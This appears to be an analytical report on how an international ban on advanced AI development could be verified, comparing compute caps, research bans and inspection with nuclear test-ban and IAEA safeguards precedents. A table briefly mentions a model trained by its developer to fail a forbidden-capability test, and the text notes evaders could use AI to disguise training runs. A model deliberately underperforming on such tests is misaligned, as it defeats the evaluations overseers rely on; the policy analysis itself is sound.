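Some useful AI research takes little equipment. Gundlach and colleagues used models thousands of times smaller than today's large ones to compare designs, measure which improvements mattered and work out how the gains grow with model size. A few people could do such work on legal hardware, and nothing outside the building would reveal it.

Nuclear monitors have rarely had to worry about work that needs no large facility. A physicist with a good bomb design still needs plutonium, so the IAEA can concentrate on the material. In AI, a good idea reduces the hardware the next developer needs.

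MIRI's draft would restrict research into methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into distributed training, chip manufacturing and more efficient chips. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. An international technical body would define which research is restricted and could change that definition.

Governments would police the ban by keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, follow where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. Under the draft, supervised training runs could also be limited to approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique in a developer's code would be evidence of forbidden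 research even if no one disclosed it.

Nuclear policy offers some precedents for controlling knowledge and the people who have it. Since 1946, US law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment somebody produces it. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge. But these measures supported a system that also controlled nuclear material. AI knowledge is also widespread. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but Scher and colleagues think that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret program, but admit that a smaller effort might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware.

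A ban would almost certainly slow progress somewhat. Most researchers want legal jobs, and they build on each other's publications. The cap on training would also make it hard to test whether an idea works at scale. The size of the slowdown is unknown, and Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of research bans among the topics that still need study.

If the parties could tolerate a hundredfold fall over 20 years in the computation needed for a dangerous model, efficiency could improve by a factor of at most 1.26 a year, since 1.26^20 is about 100. To slow improvement to that rate from a factor of 3 a year, the ban would have to eliminate about four-fifths of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. Even a ban that only cut the rate to 1.5 would delay the hundredfold fall from about four years to about 11, which could be very valuable if people used the time to make AI safer.

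### Lowering the limits

Governments could also lower the limits as algorithms improve. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body do this at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

The cap on unmonitored chips would also have to come down, and it is already low. If efficiency triples each year, in two and a half years one chip could do what 16 can do today. If it grows sixfold each year, that would take about a year and a half. Each reduction would require more owners to declare their chips, many of them small companies and universities that had previously been under the cap.

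Stopping chip production would help with part of the problem, because no new chips could reach a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few factories can make advanced chips. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips are typically in use for only a few years, so a hidden stock would lose value if nobody could replace it. But owners usually retire chips because better ones are available, so during a halt they would have reason to keep old ones running. Better algorithms would also make those chips more useful each year.

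Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden capacity. They conclude that finding hidden capacity fails first as the amount of computation needed for a violation falls, because hidden sites can shrink until they look like any other building. Monitoring declared facilities would become more expensive but would still work, and new chips would still come from a few factories. Secret factories might eventually become feasible if simpler chips were enough for a violation, but they would be larger and easier to find than the computing sites they supplied.

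Their reasoning is sound, and the problem already exists at MIRI's limit. A site with 1,000 H100s could exceed that limit in a month, yet it is too small for satellites to identify reliably.

Their optimism about the other two tasks needs qualifying because they consider only specialized AI chips, not ordinary processors or the graphics cards in gaming computers. That is reasonable while dangerous training takes thousands of specialized chips. If consumer hardware became enough for such training, inspectors would have no short list of facilities to monitor, and counting new AI chips would miss much of the relevant equipment. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Their proposed agreement therefore depends on the research ban taking effect well before that point, and on people being willing to report violations.

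## What instruments decide and what people must judge

Inspectors can enforce a cap on chips mainly by counting, but enforcing a ban on AI research requires someone to judge whether a new idea would make AI more capable. Nuclear test-ban and safeguards bodies have long divided their work between instruments, analysts and governments, and their experience helps show how capable a monitor has to be for each task.

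### From signals to events at the CTBTO

The stations, the data center in Vienna and the member states exchange more than 30 gigabytes of data each day. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains how software at the center turns signals into three successive lists of candidate events. The first is ready an hour after an event and uses data from the underwater stations and the primary seismic stations. The second, ready at four hours, adds data from the auxiliary seismic stations and the infrasound stations. The third, ready at six hours, adds data that arrived late.

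Analysts then review the third list. They reject false events, which arise when the software combines unrelated signals, and correct the times and types of the waves. They also search the recordings for events the software missed. An event enters the final bulletin only if at least three primary stations recorded it and the evidence for it meets a minimum score.

*25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* (Qorbani, Wang and colleagues) reports that the software proposed 1.27 million events between June 1999 and May 2023. The final bulletins for that period contain 760,000 events, and a broader list that includes weaker ones contains 945,000. Analysts added many of these events themselves, so comparing the totals makes the software look more accurate than it is.

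In *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*, Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023) counted 167,966 events that analysts had added by hand between January 2010 and November 2022, about 36 a day. That is 27 percent of the broader list, or 36 percent if the lists are matched another way. If these shares held for the whole period, 605,000 to 690,000 of the 945,000 events came from the software, and analysts would then have kept about half of what it proposed.

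Analysts also changed much of what they kept. *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis on Primary Array Seismic stations* (Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni et al., 2025) found that in 2023 analysts relabeled about 117,000 signals (33 percent) as a different type of wave and corrected the arrival times of about 116,000 (42 percent). The counts are nearly equal, so the percentages must refer to different totals.

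Most of the events analysts add are small, but one that Wang and colleagues studied had a magnitude of 4.4, stronger than North Korea's first nuclear test. It happened off the coast of Chile, and eight seismic stations detected it. The software included the event in its first list but dropped it from the next two after misidentifying the type of wave at nearly every station. The network is relatively weak in that region and the researchers picked out this case, so we can't infer much from it about how often the software loses an event of that size. But it shows why the CTBTO doesn't rely on the automatic lists alone.

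Since 2018 all the analysts have used a machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to look for missed events. It finds the set of events most likely to have produced the recorded signals, using probabilities learned from the analysts' past bulletins. Between July 2018 and July 2019, its list contained 86 percent of the events in the final bulletin, compared with 70 percent for the older software, but more than half of the events it proposed were not in the bulletin. When its developers chose how much past data it should learn from, they counted a missed event as ten times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio could not be derived from the data, because it depends on how much a government would mind missing a test.

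Ali and Alamneh report in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre Seismic* that searching for missed events, with NET-VISA and by hand, supplies about 17 percent of the final bulletin. They recommend building models like NET-VISA into the automatic processing, and a panel at a CTBTO conference in September 2025 discussed how to do this (program in CTBTO, *Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing*, 2025). The CTBTO also lists other uses of machine learning for study, including spotting unusual radioactivity and failing instruments. Analysts need the help because their number has grown much more slowly than the number of events. Qorbani and colleagues estimate that at least 20 percent of the workload exceeds what the staff can handle, so the International Data Centre often brings in two outside helpers.

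### Who says that it was a test

Once analysts have finished the bulletin, software sorts its events by how relevant they might be to the treaty. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, give the typical shares:

| Category | Share of events | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not considered | 35% | Magnitude below 3.5 |
| Screened out | 32% | Depth, the comparison of body and surface waves, or underwater sound points to a source other than a nuclear explosion |
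| Insufficient data | 19% | The software could not apply any of these tests |
| Not screened out | 14% | The software could apply at least one test, and none pointed to another source |

The bulletin lists between 34,000 and 39,000 events in most years, so about 14 a day end up in the last category. Almost all of them are harmless. The software removes events that are clearly irrelevant, and is designed to do so cautiously, but it does not identify nuclear tests. It also calculates a score from the ratio of P-waves to S-waves, but the commission's working group on verification decided against using the score because it might screen out a real explosion.

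The last step belongs to the member states, which the CTBTO says have the prerogative "to make the final judgement". Most of them seem to prefer the full list to the screened one, since 117 subscribers receive the final bulletin and only 15 receive the version without the screened-out events. Belgium, for example, does its own checking. According to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Summary of activities in 2023*, its specialists reviewed 463 radiation measurements that year to assess detections the data center had flagged. They found most of the detections irrelevant to the treaty and no clear sign of a nuclear explosion in the rest.

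Many states can't judge the monitoring data themselves. In mid-2022, about a quarter of the signatories lacked a secure account for receiving the data, a national data center, or both (CTBTO, 2023). The CTBTO helped set up two more national centers in 2025. A government without specialists has to trust another government's reading of the data, even though it has the same right to judge.

On-site inspections would give all of them better evidence. Floyd, the commission's head, says in Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* that "the final confirmation must still come from what is found on the ground". But inspectors would only present their findings to the member states, which would "pronounce the final verdict", as the CTBTO explained after North Korea's 2009 test (Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK’s Announced Test*).

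### How the IAEA reaches a conclusion about a state

The IAEA, by contrast, draws its own conclusion about whether each state is keeping its safeguards obligations. According to Krawec, analysts do this roughly once a year by comparing the state's reports, the IAEA's own findings from inspections and instruments, and other sources such as news, scientific papers, satellite images and what other governments provide.

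Comparing sources of information is useful because a false statement in one may conflict with another. Suppose a state reports that a reactor was shut down all summer, but a satellite image from July shows vapor above its cooling tower. The image is a good reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that the state lied. Analysts would check the date, ask whether the operator had been testing the cooling system, and perhaps request the operating records. These steps are not technically difficult, but they require someone who knows how reactors work and which explanations are plausible.

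*AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IAEA acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, about five a day, up from 556 in 2017. Software can compare two images of a site and mark what has changed, and an analyst then has to judge whether a new building matters. In the IAEA's database of public information, software labels each article with a country, a facility and a stage in the production of nuclear material, and an AI model predicts how relevant the article is. Analysts correct any wrong labels when they review the articles.

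An IAEA workshop in January 2025 considered how much further this could go. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* concludes that AI already helps with finding public information and reviewing camera footage, but "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". Some of its reasons are outdated, such as the claim that AI does not reason, but others don't depend on how good the models are. For example, the IAEA wants people to remain in control of findings that could have serious consequences for a state.

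Parada and colleagues also point out that researchers have few past examples of secret nuclear programs to train software on, that states can take different routes to a bomb, and that experts have to label the images by hand. A state could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide its own work or to incriminate another country. A better model would help with some of these problems, but it could not increase the small number of past cases.

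### Measuring, classifying and judging

Much of the monitors' work is simpler than the question it helps answer because experts did the difficult analysis in advance. The IAEA wants to know whether a state could be making a bomb. Specialists turned this question into an amount, 8 kg of plutonium, so an inspector can look for a shortage of that size without knowing how to design a weapon. At the CTBTO, seismologists can estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude using a formula that others derived from past tests. Before any test takes place, physicists can also calculate the xenon ratios that Auer and Prior describe.

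A narrow instrument is enough to monitor a ban if experts can define a measurable quantity that stays closely tied to what the ban is meant to prevent. Otherwise, the monitors have to do something other than measure, and it helps to distinguish three kinds of task.

A measurement gives a quantity, and better instruments reduce the error. In a classification, the monitor uses indirect evidence to put a case into one of several known categories, such as earthquake or explosion. Each case has a right answer, but the method will miss some cases and raise false alarms about others. Judgment is needed when people could know all the present facts and still disagree about whether the rule applies.

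The nuclear bodies do all three. Even the test ban requires some judgment, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and governments have argued about whether it covers experiments with tiny nuclear yields. AP notes that the US State Department has publicly raised concerns about Russian and Chinese activities since 2019. In Syria, inspectors could weigh the uranium and identify the reactor, but the reactor's purpose is still in dispute.

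An AI ban would involve a different mixture:

| Task | Kind of task | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the chips at a site | Measurement | Fake chips, or chips borrowed from another site |
| Measuring the site's power | Measurement | Faulty meters or hidden supply lines |
| Totaling the FLOP in a training run | Measurement | Missing logs, or wrong assumptions about efficiency |
| Telling training from other use | Classification | Mixed or disguised work |
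| Testing a model for a forbidden ability | Classification | A model that its developer trained to fail the test |
| Deciding whether research advances a forbidden capability | Judgment | Disagreement about where an idea will lead |

Some of the measurements are difficult. Errors in totaling FLOP could hide a forbidden run at a large site, just as errors in measuring plutonium could hide missing material at a large plant. But everyone can agree on what the inspectors are trying to find out, and engineers can work on reducing the errors.

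Telling training from inference is harder, partly because some work is both. Much of the computing used to train INTELLECT-2, for example, was ordinary inference, so software that monitored only the machines doing that inference might classify the work as legal. The parties would have to agree on how to treat such cases before anyone could build a reliable classifier.

Even a low rate of false alarms would create a lot of work. The world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would make about 158,000 groups of 128. If software checked each group once a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to investigate about 158 false alarms a day. By comparison, the CTBTO's final bulletin contains roughly 100 events a day. Re-running part of a flagged group's computation might settle an alarm, but it would take more time and access than looking at a seismic recording.

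Seismologists also have the advantage that earthquakes don't change in response to detection methods, so they can test a method on hundreds of thousands of past events and expect the next earthquake to be similar. But a developer who wanted to hide a training run could study the classifier and change the program until it no longer raised an alarm. However many examples of ordinary training researchers collected, they would still have to guess what disguised training looks like.

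Judging research can require predicting how other people will use it. The transformer appeared in 2017 in a paper about machine translation. MIRI's draft restricts research on general-purpose AI but not on specific uses. A reviewer applying that rule in 2017 could have read every line of the code and repeated every experiment, and still not have known what other people would do with the design. A good reviewer might have seen its potential, but another might reasonably have approved it as a translation project.

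Regulators can turn some judgments into classifications by writing stricter rules. If supervised training runs may use only approved methods, as the draft allows, an inspector can compare the code with a list, which is much easier than judging whether an unfamiliar method is dangerous. But the list would also block harmless methods, and someone would still have to judge each new one before adding it. The list also would not help with research that inspectors never see.

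### What the precedents imply about the monitor

Judging by the nuclear record, a ban defined by hardware does not need a monitor with superhuman abilities. The CTBTO's older software, which analysts have to correct heavily, ran for almost two decades with only minor changes and still detected all six North Korean tests. Seismologists can recognize a nuclear explosion without being able to build a bomb. Likewise, an inspector could find that 1,000 chips are missing without understanding the models someone might train on them, and a seal on a server rack works the same way however capable those models are.

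This is a good argument, though it supports using narrow instruments together with skilled people. Analysts find a large share of the CTBTO's events, and the IAEA's cameras would be little use without inspectors who can interpret the images. The instruments also need constant attention. In 2025, the CTBTO and its partners carried out maintenance or technical support at more than 130 stations.

The main reason for doubt is that the states in these precedents had only human help in planning how to cheat. A government evading an AI ban could use AI to forge sales records, find weaknesses in a sensor or disguise a training run. The nuclear record has no evidence of how well monitors would do against that. The risk is probably smallest for the chip count, because even a clever plan needs real chips from one of a few factories, and inspectors could use AI too. It is greater for classification,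 where the cheater only has to change a program.

The other conclusion is that the precedents offer little guidance on a ban defined by capabilities or ideas, because neither body has enforced one. The closest parallel is the IAEA's review of scientific papers, in which analysts look for publications that don't fit what a state has declared. Parada and colleagues describe a prototype that sorted papers by the part of the nuclear fuel cycle they concern. The review works because the main routes from uranium ore to a bomb are well known, so an analyst can check whether a paper belongs to one of them and whether the state reported the work. Reviewers of AI research would often have to assess a route that nobody had tried.

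This lack of precedent leaves open whether human reviewers could do the job or whether it would take a superhuman AI, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Researchers could, for instance, give reviewers old AI papers without telling them how influential each became, and measure how often the reviewers pick out the ones that became influential.

The two conclusions are compatible, but the first depends on the technology being well understood and slow to change, which nuclear inspectors could take for granted. The weapons physics they worked with was decades old and had changed little. The calutrons in Iraq were 1940s technology, so once inspectors had identified the machines, they knew what the machines could do. Analysts in the test-ban network could learn from the records of many earlier explosions.

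AI inspectors would have no such stable body of knowledge. Somebody would have to keep revising the compute threshold, judging each time which capabilities are dangerous and how little computation they now take. Inspectors could enforce the threshold with simple instruments, but the people setting it would need to understand AI research about as well as the researchers do.

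## Access, secrecy and how much verification is enough

In early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They disagreed about other things too, but the number mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. An inspection could settle which it was, but it would also give foreign inspectors a chance to spy. The two governments never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed with Britain that August did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

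In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) presents the episode as a warning to people designing limits on AI. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than seismologists' estimates.

### Three inspections or seven

The US request had already fallen several times. President Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, called 8 to 10 inspections a substantial decrease from the 12 to 20 Washington had wanted before. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed a US negotiator had offered two to four in informal conversations held without an interpreter. The negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, part of the State Department's official record. By April 1963 the United States and Britain were offering 30 inspections over seven years,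 slightly more than four a year, according to a newspaper report from the time, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. In July Khrushchev withdrew his own offer.

The CIA director's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), published by the Office of the Historian, gives some of the technical estimates behind the US position. William Foster, who headed the US disarmament agency, expected 40 to 50 suspicious seismic events a year in the Soviet Union. Intelligence might explain up to half of them. Suppose 25 events remained unexplained, including any secret tests, and that inspectors chose among them at random and recognized every test site they visited.

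| Inspections a year | Whose figure | Chance of visiting the site of a single secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of six test sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Soviet offer | 12% | 58% |
| 6 | Foster's own view of what was acceptable | 24% | 85% |
| 7 | US request in early 1963 | 28% | 90% |
| 10 | Earlier US policy | 40% | 97% |

Six tests is a realistic number for a weapons program, since the memo mentions a new US device that would need six or eight more to become even a limited weapon. Real inspectors would have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious events, though they might also have gone to the right place and found no evidence.

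Seismologists could estimate the number of suspicious events, and the percentages follow from that, but they could not say whether a 58 percent chance of catching a six-test program was enough. Foster's staff thought the Soviets could probably hide one or a few small tests, but not a meaningful series. Someone who considered a single hidden test intolerable would have found every figure in the table inadequate.

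US officials had earlier insisted that any inspection quota rest on scientific facts and detection capabilities, according to an Eisenhower-era document put online by the human rights group ICAAD. Soviet negotiators were more open about the politics. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, Semyon Tsarapkin describes two or three inspections as an expression of good will, meant to help Washington overcome its internal difficulties. Better seismology justified part of the US reduction, so the numbers were not arbitrary. But Khrushchev thought inspections unnecessary and regarded more than three a year as spying, and better seismology could not change those views.

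### How both sides used uncertainty

Because an explosion might be muffled in a large cavity, both sides of the US test-ban debate could choose their assumptions about how easily a test could be hidden. Nancy Gallagher, who studied test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, found that the dominant US assumptions about verification made stable agreement harder. In Daley's summary of this history, opponents of a ban assumed the geology and engineering most favorable to a cheater, and treated any remaining possibility of evasion as reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters emphasized how difficult evasion would be and what a cheater would risk. Both sides made real technical claims, but neither side's standard of proof followed from the science.

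Some supporters and opponents of a test ban also went beyond the evidence. In March 1963 *Towards a Test Ban*, a pro-treaty article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, declared the cavern theory disproven. Three years later the US test Sterling showed that a cavern could muffle an explosion. *The politics of verification* (1993), a study of later talks on limiting tests, concludes that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties in US monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw.

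The argument over concealed nuclear tests continues today. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, warns that tests with yields below 500 tons would let Russia or China study a critical step in a weapon's ignition. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* argues that large concealment effects are hard to achieve in practice.

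These claims are compatible. The National Academies estimate that even a well-muffled test would have to stay below 1 kiloton to have little chance of detection. Schneider quotes a former weapons laboratory director as saying that most new designs need between 1 and 10 kilotons for an adequate test. A cautious cheater could therefore do small experiments but not properly test most new designs. The remaining disagreement is about how much those small experiments matter, and more sensors would not resolve it.

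Mayhew and colleagues, several of whom helped negotiate nuclear agreements, say that certainty is unattainable and that negotiators aim for "sufficient confidence", a political standard. Each state decides what counts as a significant violation and how likely detection has to be. What counts as sufficient also changes as an agreement succeeds. Hiding 10 percent of 4,000 warheads matters much less than hiding 10 percent of 100, and one or two hidden warheads could be decisive if everyone else had none. The same would be true of a halt to AI development, because a secret project gains a larger advantage when all its rivals have stopped. The parties might therefore demand more certainty as the ban became more effective.

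How strictly an arms control agreement is verified seems to depend on more than how dangerous the weapons are. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how deep inspectors' access goes and whether inspections start automatically. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which they think politics explains better. START I, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range missiles, scored 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. The researchers chose how to weight the features themselves during a two-day event, so the exact scores are not very reliable. But the ranking supports their view that two rivals with equal power to demand access from each other tend to agree on stricter inspections than a large group of states does.

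### What inspectors might learn

Khrushchev's fear of spying illustrates a general problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can show it weaknesses to exploit in a later war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough for the inspecting state and still safe for the host. Sometimes no such level exists, even though both states would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

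*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says the secrecy problem depends on three things: how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information the inspection reveals, and how much the rival already knows from spying. In Iraq, for example, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he worried that foreign powers could use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. A government can therefore have reasons to refuse access even when it is not hiding a forbidden weapon.

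Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others: how easily an observer can distinguish forbidden from permitted activity, and how far the technology is integrated into civilian industry. Daley describes their comparison of missiles with biotechnology and places AI computing between the two. The table also includes nuclear reactors.

| Technology | Can an observer distinguish the forbidden activity? | Integration into civilian industry | Verification so far |
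|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes, silos are large, fixed and visible from space | Very low | Satellites alone for the first US–Soviet limits, later also inspections |
| Nuclear reactors | Partly, since inspectors can measure the fuel | High, but in a specialized industry | IAEA safeguards |
| Biotechnology | Poorly, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons | Very high | No standing system |
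| AI data centers | The largest buildings yes, the forbidden training run no | Very high | None |

The comparison explains only part of the record. Talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention also failed because of disputes over export controls and defensive research. Harack and colleagues add that the great powers did not consider secret violations a serious threat to their security.

Reactors are the most encouraging comparison for AI because the IAEA inspects a large civilian industry. But Mayhew and colleagues point out that safeguards inspectors mostly have to protect commercial secrets, such as a plant's process design. Inspecting a large AI data center could be more like inspecting a weapons laboratory than a power plant, because the same chips may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the military. Daley notes that an inspector checking one training run could also learn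 how fast a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable work.

### Nuclear compromises

The fear of spying did not stop all nuclear inspections. In his letter, Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place and could examine it freely. Several later compromises used the same idea.

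Negotiators later used the term "managed access" for a broader version of this. The host state may cover equipment, restrict which rooms inspectors enter, or limit what they measure, but it must then help them check compliance in some other way. Its officials usually escort the inspectors. Safeguards agreements give states the right to do this, provided the escorts do not delay or hinder the inspectors.

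The two sides also have to agree on equipment. The host worries that a foreign instrument secretly records more than it should, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the host therefore certifies an instrument before anyone uses it near a warhead, and inspectors need a way to authenticate it, or confirm that its readings are genuine.

An information barrier is a stricter way to protect secrets. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, but its electronics show inspectors only whether the result falls within an agreed range. The range has to be a compromise, because a positive result reveals details of the warhead's design if the range is too narrow, and a cheater can pass with other radioactive material if it is too wide.

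The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a system of this kind for plutonium between 1996 and 2002. They stopped when political interest faded, before resolving questions about how to authenticate the equipment. Researchers have continued to improve information barriers since then, but no treaty has used one on a warhead. The nuclear record is therefore strong evidence that states will accept escorts and restricted rooms, but much weaker evidence that they will trust a machine to check a secret that inspectors can't see.

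### The inspections nobody has carried out

The test-ban treaty of 1996 sets no annual quota for inspections, which avoids the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven. A member state can request an inspection after any suspicious event, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council have to vote for it. The council has 96 hours to decide. If 22 members vote against or abstain, there is no inspection, however suspicious the seismic signal was.

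The inspection area may cover at most 1,000 square kilometers and extend no more than 50 kilometers in any direction. Within it, the host country can declare restricted-access sites of up to 4 square kilometers each and 50 square kilometers in total, which is 5 percent of the largest allowed area. The host must demonstrate compliance at those sites by other means.

States cannot use this procedure until the treaty is in force, but the disputed signals from Lop Nor in June 2020 suggest how it might work in practice. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two small events are nearly 60 kilometers apart, so a single inspection area could not include both unless analysts first located them more accurately. At least 30 governments would also have to vote to inspect a nuclear-armed state on the basis of a very weak signal.

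The same procedure would be slow for AI because a site with 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's training limit before the council had to decide on a request.

### Daley's argument that the problems feed each other

Daley considers an agreement weaker than a ban, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size and allow a joint body to monitor it. Both could continue to develop AI, but neither would surprise the other. Daley thinks states would want this only if none expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

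Even this agreement could run into a feedback loop. Suppose each data center reports daily whether it stayed within its declared limits. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, power data and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory starts its largest experiments. AI makes such analysis easier, and a rival could store today's reports until better software is available. The host therefore provides less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Politicians who oppose the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can make agreement harder.

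That conclusion is plausible but not always true. Better seismology helped the United States reduce its demand from at least 12 inspections to seven. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. In both cases, the new methods gave the inspecting side more assurance without a matching loss of secrecy for the host. The loop is most likely when a method reveals compliance and secrets together, as a detailed log of a training run would.

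A strict ban might avoid some of the loop for the same reason. An inspector who confirms that a chip is switched off learns nothing about its owner's algorithms. But if the parties wanted to allow some uses of AI, inspectors would have to check what the chips were running, and the problem would return.

Daley's remedy is filterability, a requirement that the monitoring system separate evidence of compliance from everything else and that the inspected state be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see would not be enough. Daley also proposes that independent experts try to defeat the system under rules agreed in advance, so that politicians can't invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement comes close. Both proposals are meant to slow the loop, but Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable. Intelligence agencies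 could also still combine the official reports with anything else they knew.

### Can privacy-preserving checks solve this?

Baker is more optimistic. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. They also let foreign inspectors near sensitive equipment. Baker therefore expects worries about secrecy to be manageable once engineers can inspect chips without exposing what is on them.

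Harack and colleagues describe how such checks might work. They make the pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use the same kinds of chips for secret work. As the owner's chips run, the system produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes what data and code the chips used without revealing either. The owner later sends the encrypted data to a neutral data center that both sides have built and inspected. Software there checks that the data match the commitment, tests them against the rules, and reports only the result.

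The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices on the network cables between chips. The Oxford group prefers not to design new chip features, because nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Devices on the cables can be simpler, so both sides could inspect them or manufacture them together. The group thinks engineers might design, build and install such devices within months of focused effort.

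This would be a good answer to Coe and Vaynman's problem, because a check that revealed only compliance would give a rival nothing else to exploit, but it is still only a design. Harack and colleagues classify rules on data center computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after about five years of serious work. Nobody has shown that the security features in existing chips would withstand attacks by a major intelligence agency, or what the network devices would cost across millions of chips. The neutral data center might be the hardest part, because it would hold both sides' secrets and be an extremely valuable target for spies. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but that work does not show that a whole system would resist a hostile state.

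Baker's conclusion depends on the same missing technology, so history supports only part of it. States have tolerated inspectors near their secrets, but they did so after years of negotiating specific instruments and procedures. No country has yet let a rival's equipment into a data center used for its most sensitive AI work.

### Testing methods before there is a treaty

Scientists can begin some of this work before governments agree on a ban. In 1958 a Conference of Experts in Geneva outlined a monitoring system for a complete test ban but did not test it. Pierce Corden recounts that further research showed underground tests were harder to monitor than the experts had expected.

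The Group of Scientific Experts began work in Geneva in 1976 and had time to run tests. In a worldwide trial in 1984, seismologists from rival blocs exchanged basic measurements of seismic signals. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings. From 1995 they ran a prototype of the permanent system, in which stations sent data to an experimental center. When diplomats finished the treaty in 1996, they could build on methods that many countries had already tried together.

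Daley takes this as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, but thinks AI is developing too fast for a process that takes two decades. He suggests short, repeated trials in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies measure what a monitoring device detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Each country could start by running its own trials.

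Recent diplomacy has focused more on political contact than on testing verification instruments. Public appeals such as the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" can build support for an agreement, but they don't show which instruments work. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

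An incident channel is closer to the mutual warning that Daley describes than to a ban, because it depends on what each government chooses to tell the other and does not require inspections. But the dialogue could let technical experts from both countries plan joint trials. In a modest first trial, each side could attach the same network device to a cluster doing unclassified work, invite the other side's engineers to try to extract secrets from the device's output, and publish what the engineers learned.

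## From detecting a violation to stopping it

Even a monitoring device that leaked no secrets would only show each side what the other was doing, and governments would still have to act in time. Detection means noticing a forbidden activity, and attribution means establishing who is responsible. Warning time is the time that then remains before the violator gets what it wanted. A response can stop the violator from getting it only if the response takes effect within that time.

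### How fast material can become a bomb

Safeguards agreements commit the IAEA to the "timely detection" of a diversion. To decide what counts as timely, its experts estimate the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA assumes the state has already built the necessary workshops, practiced with substitute materials, and tested the rest of the bomb. The estimates leave out transport and final assembly.

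The timeliness goals are the IAEA's target times for detection. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes them from the 2001 edition of the agency's glossary.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials in fresh fuel or chemical compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
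| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The IAEA may set longer goals for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared activities.

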